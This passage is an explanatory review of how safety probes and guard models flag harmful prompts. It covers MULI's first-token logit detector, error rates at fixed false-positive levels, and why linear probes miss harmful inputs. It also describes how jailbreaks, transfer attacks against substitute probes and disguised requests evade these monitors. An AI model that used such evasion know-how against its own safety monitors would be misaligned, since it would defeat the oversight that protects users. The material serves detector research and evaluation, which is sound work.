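# How Toxic Prompts Evade Safety Probes and Guard Models

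## Probes, guard models and how their errors are counted

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a large language model computes while it processes a prompt, and estimates from them whether the prompt is harmful. Developers add such detectors because chat models with safety training refuse most harmful requests but still answer some, and they also refuse some harmless ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

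Probes and guard models both miss some harmful prompts. A prompt can look benign at the point where the probe takes its reading and still draw a harmful answer from the model. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses "toxic" for prompts that may lead a model to produce a harmful response. Most researchers use "toxic" and "harmful" more or less interchangeably, in a sense close to this one.

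### What exists before the first word of the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the user's text reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the reply. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

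The model converts the last layer's activation into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass, which ends with the probabilities for the first response token (*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, 2025). In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and feeds each new token back in. So before the answer begins, the server has computed an activation for every prompt token at every layer and a full set of logits for the first response token. A detector can use any of these without running the model again.

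It matters which token the detector reads. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activation for a token halfway through the prompt cannot reflect later tokens. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared two positions late enough to reflect the whole request: the last token of the user's instruction, and the final prompt token, which belongs to the template and comes right before the reply. Across 15 models, readings at the final prompt token tracked whether the model went on to refuse, while readings at the end of the instruction were largely independent of it.

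### The linear probe

A linear probe reduces an activation to one number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the prompt.

A probe with w = (1, 3, −2) and b = 0.5 gives the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 2 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. Many probes then use the sigmoid function to convert the score to an estimated probability, here about 18%. A quite different activation, (5, −2, 0.5), also scores −1.5. As Tsatsos points out, the probe responds only to movement along w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

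To train a probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the language model, saves the activations, and fits w and b so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low. The language model itself does not change. The usual method is logistic regression, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Tsatsos used only 450 prompts from the XSTest test suite, of which 200 were unsafe and 250 were safe but contained the same alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Others use far more, such as the roughly 87,000 labelled examples in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025).

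The vector h can also be an average over several tokens. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of each prompt, and Oldfield and colleagues averaged over all of them. If h is instead the logits of the first response token, the same formula gives a detector based on how the model would begin its response.

### The guard model

A guard model takes text as input and outputs a verdict. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) classifies the user's request before the main model receives it, and outputs a policy category that reduces to "safe" or "unsafe". Many guards can classify answers as well as prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which *TRACE* (2026) describes, comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its training data consists of 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

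A guard model's yes-or-no verdict is based on a score. Hu and colleagues calculated this score for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, by subtracting the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe". A developer can compare the score with any threshold, just as with a probe's score, and so count the errors of both in the same way.

Probes and guard models differ most in their inputs. The four guards that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses for comparison, including Llama Guard 3, classify raw text and have no access to another model's activations. A guard therefore relies on its own interpretation of the prompt, which may be worse than that of the model it protects, particularly if the guard is much smaller. A probe relies on what the main model has computed, so it cannot detect harm that does not show up in the activations along w. The probe also needs far less computation, since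 it adds only one weighted sum, while a guard requires a full pass through a second language model.

Guards can also run at different stages. An input classifier checks the prompt and an output classifier checks the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) favour an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. This classifier checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Hu and colleagues note that if a guard waits until the answer is complete, the user may already have read it. Probes can also run while the model writes, but a probe on the final prompt token finishes before the answer begins.

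### Two events that share the word "jailbreak"

Cunningham and colleagues use "jailbreak" for prompting strategies that aim to get around a model's safeguards and extract harmful information. When a model also has a detector, the term covers two separate events. The model can answer a request it should refuse, and the detector can fail to raise a flag because its score stays below the threshold.

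To succeed, an attacker needs a single prompt that both gets the model to comply and keeps the probe's score below the threshold. If the model complies but the score is too high, the system blocks the exchange, and if the score stays low, the model may still refuse. The answer must also be useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had hidden requests from an earlier set of classifiers, and found that the disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They warn that the gap between the two suggests an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

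This makes the claim that "most prompts evaded the probe" hard to interpret on its own. The model may refuse some of those prompts anyway, and others may have lost their harmful content when they were rewritten. Kramár and colleagues faced the second problem when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro recast harmful cyber requests as stories. A recast request could be benign, so they used an automated grader to check that the model's response was harmful.

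Error rates also depend on whether the labels describe the prompt or the whole interaction. A detector that is good at spotting harmful prompts can be poor at predicting unsafe interactions, and vice versa. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 prompts alone, with no extra training, and scored its verdicts against whether the whole interaction was unsafe. It caught 73% of the unsafe interactions, but only about 5% of the prompts it flagged belonged to unsafe interactions.

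### What the attacker has to work with

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, which for a probe means the language model's weights along with w, b and the threshold. The attacker can then calculate how any change to the prompt would move the score. Few real attackers know this much about a commercial system. NIST studies this case mainly because it tests a defence against the worst-case adversary.

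In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the responses. If the system returns the detector's score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the prompt is still blocked. If it returns only whether the prompt was blocked, most changes will appear to do nothing. A chat product may reveal even less, because a user who gets a refusal cannot always tell whether it came from the detector or the model. Limited feedback slows an attacker down but does not make evasion impossible. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, though much of that research concerns images, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, which is not possible with words.

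Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, and one of them is especially suited to probes. If a company builds its product on a model with public weights and keeps its probe secret, an attacker can run the same model, train a substitute probe on public data, and look for prompts that get past the substitute. NIST calls this general approach a transfer attack. Whether it works depends on how similar the two probes are.

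The level of access also limits what a test can prove. A static jailbreak, which was already in circulation and not designed against the detector being tested, shows how well the detector handles existing attacks. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector or feedback from it, which makes it a much harder test.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt raises both, so a detector can reach any recall by flagging more prompts. Recall therefore means very little without the false positive rate.

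The remedy is to compare recall at the same false positive rate. Mishra and colleagues did this to compare activation readings with the model's own refusals. They counted how many benign prompts the model refused, set each reading's threshold to flag the same number, and then tested the harmful prompts. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

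The fixed false positive rate has to be very low because toxic prompts are rare in ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues measured a recall of 42.5% for their first-token detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If a detector with those rates screened 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were toxic, it would flag 999 of the 999,000 benign prompts. It would also flag about 425 of the toxic prompts and miss the other 575. About 30% of its 1,424 flags would be correct.

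Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would be a poor measure here. This detector makes 1,574 mistakes, while one that never flagged anything would make 1,000 and so score as more accurate.

The table varies the assumptions. Its last row uses the 81.2% recall that the same detector reached at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Toxic prompts per million | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Toxic prompts caught | Share of flags that are right |
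|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 42.5% | 990 | 4,250 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 42.5% | 999 | 425 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 42.5% | 1,000 | about 43 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 81.2% | 9,990 | 812 | 8% |

The first three rows use the same detector and differ only in traffic. Test sets tend to make detectors look better than they would in use because they contain a larger share of toxic prompts. The test set behind the 42.5% figure has 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts, a far higher toxic share than in the example, and about 97% of the detector's flags would be right on that mix. The set is also small for setting a threshold. Since 0.1% of 4,721 is about five prompts, the threshold depends on a handful of unusual benign prompts.

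A false positive rate also depends on the kind of benign prompt being tested. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify prompts, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short ones but 14% of legitimate cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. The probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in another collection. The developer has to decide which mistakes matter more. Kramár and colleagues gave errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose their thresholds, reasoning that real attacks are very rare.

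Recall similarly depends on the harmful prompts in the test, and the problem is more serious here. A recall of 42.5% is an average over a fixed collection, but an attacker doesn't draw at random from that collection and can keep rewriting a request until one version gets through.

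## Reading toxicity from the first token of the response

The detector behind the 42.5% figure is Moderation Using LLM Introspection (MULI), which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. MULI needs no guard model and adds almost no computation. It applies a linear probe to the logits of the first response token, so its classification depends only on how the model would begin its reply.

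### From refusals to refusal words

A chat model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Hu and colleagues observed that toxic prompts raise the chance of a refusal even when the model ends up answering them. If a model refuses a toxic prompt in 20 runs out of 100, someone who asks once will probably get the harmful answer. But that refusal rate would be very unusual for a harmless question, so a detector can use the difference in rates to identify toxic prompts.

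To measure it, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt from Llama 2, Meta's chat model from 2023. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of several stock refusal phrases. The probability of refusal is then

PoR(x) = (refusals among 100 sampled answers to prompt x) / 100

The test set was 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. With the best threshold, PoR classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly, but it was useless at low false positive rates. With one false alarm allowed among the benign prompts, it caught none of the toxic ones, probably because the model refused a few benign prompts all 100 times. No prompt can score higher than that, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those prompts can't flag any toxic ones either. Sampling 100 answers is also far too slow for a live service.

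Refusals tend to open with the same few words, though, and this gives a shortcut. Instead of sampling whole answers, one can add up the probabilities that the first response token is a refusal word:

PoRT(x) = Σ Prob(t), summed over all refusal tokens t

Reading toxicity from the first token takes a single forward pass and has no sampling error. With "Sorry" as the only refusal token and each measure's threshold set at its median, PoRT and PoR classified 86% of the 200 prompts the same way. However, the logit for "Sorry" correlated only weakly with the probability of refusal, so the two measures flag roughly the same prompts but agree much less on how suspicious each one is.

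Hu and colleagues scored prompts by the logits of three words, because raw logits worked better than probabilities in practice. With no benign prompts flagged, the logit for "Sorry" detected 5% of the toxic prompts, "Cannot" 10% and "I" 24%. Although "I" worked best, it is the least specific to refusals. Llama 2 usually refuses when it begins an answer with "I", but another model could just as well begin a helpful answer that way.

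### From three words to the whole vocabulary

Llama 2's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, and people choosing among them by hand would not necessarily pick the most informative ones. MULI therefore starts with all of them and uses logistic regression to select the informative ones.

The detector first transforms the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and each probability p becomes its log-odds, ln(p) − ln(1 − p). MULI then subtracts each token's average over the training prompts and divides by its standard deviation, so that all tokens are on the same scale. With l(x) for the vector of first-token logits, the whole transform is

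f*(l) = Norm( ln(Softmax(l)) − ln(1 − Softmax(l)) )

and the detector's score is the familiar weighted sum:

score(x) = w·f*(l(x)) + b

The log-odds matter because nearly all first tokens have tiny probabilities, and MULI depends on large relative changes in them. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.1% to 1%, the model will still almost never start with it, and the probability has risen by only 0.009. The log-odds, however, rise from −6.9 to −4.6, which is a large change.

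Hu and colleagues checked this by retraining the detector with other transforms. With plain probabilities, recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 42.54% to 0.28%, which is one toxic prompt out of 362. Log-probabilities gave the same 42.54% as log-odds, as expected, because the two differ only by ln(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small.

Training looks for the w and b that minimise

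Σ BCE( sigmoid(score(x)), y ) + λ‖w‖₁

Here y is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a benign one. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)], where q is the estimated probability that the prompt is toxic. The second term, the L1 or "lasso" penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Every non-zero weight adds to this penalty, so training pushes a weight towards zero unless it helps reduce errors.

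The penalty mattered less than the size of the training set would suggest. ToxicChat has only 5,082 training prompts and the detector has several times as many weights, so without a penalty it could memorise the prompts. Removing the penalty lowered recall from 81.22% to 77.90% at a 1% false positive rate, but raised it to 45.03% at a 0.1% rate. That rise amounts to nine toxic prompts, which is too few to conclude much from.

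MULI's weights give some idea of what it picks up. When Hu and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat, the weights for "Cannot" and "Unable" were among the largest 1% on the toxic side, while the weight for "Sorry" was close to zero. When they trained it on a different dataset, "Sorry" moved into the top 3%. Words that open a willing answer, such as "Sure" and "Yes", were generally less useful than refusal words. The researchers suggest that MULI may rely partly on the model's tendency to refuse.

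### How much it caught

The main experiment compares MULI with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as they were in 2024. The table gives recall on two datasets at two false positive rates.

| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.22% | 42.54% | 88.65% | 66.85% |
| Logit for "Cannot" alone | 33.98% | 8.29% | 43.66% | 2.00% |
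| Llama Guard | 49.72% | 5.25% | 67.52% | 7.29% |
| OpenAI moderation | 38.95% | 6.08% | 81.59% | 63.74% |

On ToxicChat, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, MULI caught 154 of the 362 toxic prompts, while Llama Guard caught 19 and OpenAI's service caught 22. The logit of one hand-picked word, which needs no training, did slightly better than Llama Guard and OpenAI's service. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each prompt was toxic. It caught 71.8% of the toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1.4%. At the same rate, MULI caught 86.7%.

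MULI had an advantage because it had trained on other ToxicChat prompts labelled by the same rules, while the researchers used Llama Guard with its default instructions and OpenAI's service without changes. Some of the gap may reflect different definitions of toxicity.

Results on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, support that suspicion. Hu and colleagues extracted and labelled a subset of its prompts. On this data, OpenAI's service nearly matched MULI at 0.1% and beat it at 0.01%, by 56.95% to 53.62%. The researchers attribute the change to easier prompts, because OpenAI's service scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. Knowing the labellers' rules also helps most on ambiguous prompts.

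The tests across datasets remove part of the advantage:

- MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M caught 33.43% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at 0.1%, still far more than its two rivals.
- MULI trained on ToxicChat caught 31.31% on LMSYS-Chat-1M. This is less than half of what it caught after training on that dataset, and about half of what OpenAI's service caught.

Hu and colleagues describe the loss from switching datasets as slight. That is fair for the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and fell only from 98.23 to 95.86 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. But the description is hard to reconcile with recall at 0.1%, the measure they consider most relevant in practice.

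The fairest comparison is probably on a third dataset, which OpenAI had published for evaluating moderation systems and which neither version of MULI was trained on. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two versions caught 24.90% and 25.86% of toxic prompts, while Llama Guard caught 14.56% and OpenAI's service 15.13%. MULI's lead was about ten percentage points, compared with 36 on ToxicChat.

The most surprising result is how well the classifier works with little training data. Hu and colleagues trained one version on ten prompts, nine benign and one toxic, and it caught 13.81% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a 0.1% false-positive rate, more than twice as many as either rival. The figure rose to 32.87% with 100 prompts, dipped to 27.90% with 1,000, and reached 41.44% with 4,000. One toxic example can't teach a classifier what toxicity is, so the information must already be in the logits,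 in a form simple enough to find much of it with a handful of prompts.

### Better-aligned models make better detectors

If the information comes from the model's safety training, a model with little of that training should make a poor detector. Hu and colleagues built MULI on 15 base models and found broadly this pattern. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat, the version built on Llama 2 13B caught 46.13% of toxic prompts, Vicuna 7B 32.87%, Llama 3 8B 28.73% and Mistral 7B 27.62%. The version built on GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, caught 9.39%.

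They also gave models a security score, defined as 100% minus the share of human-written jailbreaks that succeeded against the model in HarmBench, a standard test suite. Models with higher scores tended to make better detectors. The models also differ in size, age and general ability, so alignment may not explain all of this correlation. GPT-2 never learned to refuse anything, yet the detector built on it caught 40.88% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. That is less than Llama Guard's 49.72% but far more than chance, so some of the signal must come from the subject or style of the prompt rather than from refusal.

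Many developers quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. With Llama 2 7B, quantisation reduced MULI's recall from 43.92% to 18.23%. (The first figure differs slightly from 42.54% because it comes from a separate run.) Hu and colleagues do not establish whether quantisation weakened the refusals themselves or only made the small probabilities that MULI reads less precise. Either way, a developer who tests the detector on the full model and then deploys a quantised one could greatly overestimate its recall.

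Because MULI depends on alignment, it works worst on models that often answer harmful requests, the ones that most need an external detector. If a user fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training, the detector is likely to stop working too. Hu and colleagues suggest running MULI on a separate, well-aligned model in such cases, but detection then requires extra computation.

### What MULI missed

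Hu and colleagues looked at the prompts that MULI scored most wrongly and found that all of them seemed borderline. The toxic prompts with low scores included extremely long ones with a little harmful content, and inconspicuous jailbreak attempts.

One of the three lowest-scoring toxic prompts in ToxicChat asks whether two professional biographies name the same people or organisations. One biography has a degrading sentence about a named academic in the middle, but the rest of the text and the task are harmless. The user also wants a plain yes or no, which makes the response less likely to start with a refusal word. In a similar miss from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a parody about cooking children appears among lines of software output, and the actual request at the end is to say hello to a friend.

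Other missed prompts are short. One asks for the recipe of Walter White, the drug-making chemist in the television series *Breaking Bad*, without naming a drug. Another asks for the model's opinion of someone the user considers terrible. It's debatable whether that prompt is toxic, so the mistake may be the labeller's.

The benign prompt in ToxicChat that MULI scores highest asks for naughty lines to use on a partner. A false positive rate of 0.01% allows no false positives among the 4,721 benign prompts, so this request alone sets the threshold. Only 87 toxic prompts scored above it. If the labellers had called it toxic, MULI's measured recall would have been higher without any change to the detector.

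The ToxicChat results don't show how well MULI detects jailbreaks. Of the 362 toxic test prompts, 91 are jailbreaks, but Hu and colleagues report a single recall for all 362, which is 42.54% at a 0.1% false positive rate. MULI missed 208 prompts at that rate, so it could have caught most of the jailbreaks or none of them.

Jailbreaks may make this method less reliable, because a successful jailbreak by definition moves the model away from refusing. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, found that some attacks suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, though traces of it often persist earlier. The first word of the response is also an imperfect guide. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared harmful prompts that a model refused with jailbreak versions of the same prompts that succeeded.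 In about 10% of the pairs, both answers began with the same word. A detector that used only the chosen word could not tell such a pair apart, but MULI still could because it uses the whole set of logits.

### Tests since 2024

Hu and colleagues did not test MULI against adversarial attacks, and they list this among its limitations. No later study appears to have done so. Its robustness to adaptive attacks is therefore unknown.

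The only later test found is in *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which retrained MULI to predict whether the model's finished answer would be harmful, a different task from its original one. The test used two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Three other language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. The results are F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are right, on a scale up to 100.

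| Detector | ToxicChat, Llama 3.1 | ToxicChat, Qwen3 | WildJailbreak, Llama 3.1 | WildJailbreak, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 65.85 | 55.83 | 51.11 | 40.76 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 66.51 | 55.24 | 69.06 | 69.08 |
| ForeSight | 79.29 | 81.49 | 70.46 | 72.48 |

On ToxicChat, MULI performed as well as a far newer guard model, even though the guard also received the first ten tokens of the answer. On WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak prompts, MULI performed much worse than the guard. ForeSight, the researchers' own detector, reads activations from many layers just after the first response token. Its lead over MULI suggests that the activations at this point contain information about harm that is missing from the logits.

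MULI also transferred badly. When trained on ToxicChat, it averaged an F1 of 51.65 on four other datasets with Llama 3.1 and 22.56 with Qwen3. These numbers come from the developers of a rival method, who used MULI for a task it was not designed for, so they are weak evidence about how well it spots toxic prompts. F1 also measures performance at only one threshold and can't be compared with recall at a 0.1% false positive rate.

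### Newer detectors built on the same idea

Several groups have tried to get more out of the start of the answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, replaced single refusal words with whole opening phrases. Their detector calculates how probable the model finds a set of refusals and a set of agreements as the beginning of its answer, averages the log-probabilities within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

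score(x) = average for refusals − average for agreements

An automatic search picks the phrases for each model, using only a few dozen example prompts. Across eight models, the average F1 over five datasets ranged from 78.6 to 86.1. Asking the same models whether a prompt was harmful gave 82.9 to 86.7, so for most of them the probabilities of a few opening phrases classified prompts nearly as well as an explicit judgement, with much less computation.

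*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no list of safety-related words can be complete, because such words depend too much on context. It instead has a model grade the user's prompt for maliciousness from 0 to 9 and reads the first-token logits of the ten digits. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. In a second query, the model grades how benign the prompt is, and the detector combines the two scores. Unlike refusal words, the digits are a fixed set with a clear order. This method takes extra computation, since the model has to process the prompt again with grading instructions.

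Other detectors read more than one token position or layer. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the 50 highest logits at each of the first five answer positions. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the last prompt token's activations at every layer and reports 96.39% accuracy with 2.00% false positives on RealToxicityPrompts. MULI caught 42.54% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and on a different dataset, so the higher figure doesn't show that the activation-based detector is better.

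*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, with a detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks. Four of MULI's five creators worked on the paper, but its detector classifies the prompt itself and does not use first-token logits. It targets human-written, reusable jailbreaks shared online, which is an easier task than recognising every kind of toxic request. The researchers retrained the detector every week and assumed that attackers did not know it existed.

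A simpler first-token signal, the model's confidence, has been much less dependable. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of the model's most likely first token, expecting jailbreaks to leave a model less sure of how to begin. They report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random benign prompt, where 0.5 is chance. For hand-written jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B, the AUC was 0.92. For the automatically generated AutoDAN jailbreaks against Vicuna 13B, it was 0.05, because these prompts usually made the model more confident than benign ones did. Adding a short instruction before each prompt and rescaling the logits raised the AUC to 0.94.

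## Why a linear probe can miss a harmful prompt

A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's component along its weight vector w, so the probe can miss a harmful prompt whose activation differs from those of benign prompts mainly in other directions. Any linear probe can fail this way, but failure is much more likely when the probe has learned a proxy for harm or reads the wrong token.

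### The one direction that counts

Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above zero. The activations that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, and the distance from an activation h to that boundary is

distance = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by ‖w‖ is necessary because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary.

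A linear probe with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 gives the activation h = (3, 1) a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Since ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, h lies 8/5 = 1.6 units from the boundary, and moving it 1.6 units in the direction opposite to w brings the score to zero. The direction (4, −3) is at right angles to w, because 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, so moving h along it leaves the score at 8. One step takes h to (7, −2), and ten steps take it to (43, −29), which is 50 units from where it began.

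Moving a flagged prompt's activation along (4, −3) doesn't change its score, so the probe still flags it. But if a harmful prompt differs from a benign one only along (4, −3), the two have the same score and no threshold can separate them. So the probe misses a harmful prompt when its difference from benign prompts is mostly at right angles to w, or when something else in the prompt shifts the activation back in the direction opposite to w.

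When an activation has two numbers, only one direction is at right angles to w. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to w. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, with w, so the activation can move 64 units and end up only about one unit closer to the boundary or further from it. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the same point about a network's final layer, where the part of the activation that the layer's weights multiply to zero never affects the output. The paper adds that this part is not guaranteed to contain useful information.

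A high-dimensional network can also store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can give each feature its own direction if it tolerates some overlap. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the overlap with five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. When the first feature and its neighbour are both active, a reading along the first feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. If a feature on the far side of the pentagon were active instead of the neighbour, the reading would fall to 0.19, even though the first feature is as active as before. Overlaps are far smaller in thousands of dimensions, but a long prompt activates many features and their effects could add up. This is an inference from a toy model rather than a result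 about safety probes.

Activations also vary less freely than their thousands of dimensions suggest. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated how many dimensions the variation effectively fills at the template token where a model settles on refusing or answering. Across four models the estimate was between 8 and 15, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens. Still, 15 dimensions leave 14 at right angles to w. An attacker also chooses words rather than activations, and there may be no prompt that produces a particular activation.

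### A substitute for harm

Training finds whatever w separates the labelled examples. If the harmful examples share a way of phrasing things, the probe can learn the phrasing.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on seven models' activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but the classifiers caught only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful collections they had not trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the original datasets, which suggests that their harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart without any understanding of harm.

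The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the prompts' harmful content but keep their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had evidently learned the structure of the requests.

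Better training data can avoid the worst of this. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on a different mix of prompts. These probes caught 96% to 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the two collections on which the earlier classifiers failed. But even a real harm signal can depend on context. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary chat with prompts that have the model use software tools. The direction for harm differed between the two settings, and the chat direction had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91 on the tool prompts, depending on the model.

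A probe can also make good predictions from directions that the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least squares. They broke the activations down into perpendicular directions that vary independently, and showed that the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction in which activations barely vary can get an enormous weight. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10, while a much more informative direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets only 0.25. If λ/n is 0.1, the first weight drops to about 0.01 and the second hardly changes.

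The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with people's birth years. The probe without a penalty predicted the years most accurately. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, to see if the model's answer would change accordingly. The error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no replacement, while the best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. Part of the unpenalised probe's accuracy is probably due to overfitting, because the researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. Safety probes may also find a direction that doesn't affect the model's answer, but this is an inference, because they usually use logistic regression, often with a penalty.

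Conversely, one direction may hold only part of the information. In experiments on small artificial tasks, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction from the activations did not erase the information the probe had used.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A linear probe trained to detect harm may instead learn to detect whether the model will refuse. In ordinary training data, the model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most benign ones, so harmful prompts and refused prompts are nearly the same set, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which it learned to detect. The difference only matters when the model answers a harmful prompt, which is when a detector is most useful.

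In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in several open chat models, as Levine recounts. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and concluded that the refusal direction does not also represent harmfulness, although many researchers had assumed it did.

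They found that harmful prompts the models had answered mostly had activations similar to those of refused harmful prompts at the last token of the user's instruction. At the final prompt token, the activations of the answered harmful prompts resembled those of harmless prompts that the models had answered. Harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. A probe on the final prompt token could therefore classify a successful jailbreak as benign, even though an activation a few tokens earlier still marks it as harmful. This fits what Mishra and colleagues found at the same two positions across 15 models.

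Zhao and colleagues also calculated a direction for each signal by subtracting average activations. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. If a probe's w pointed exactly along the refusal direction, the probe would register only about a tenth of any change along the harmfulness direction.

To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers added a question to each prompt. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Pushing the activations of harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the prompt, while the refusal direction mainly made the model more inclined to say no.

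Several later studies also separate the two signals:

- *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that base models, which have had no chat training, already represent harmfulness, and that their chat versions have a stronger refusal signal.
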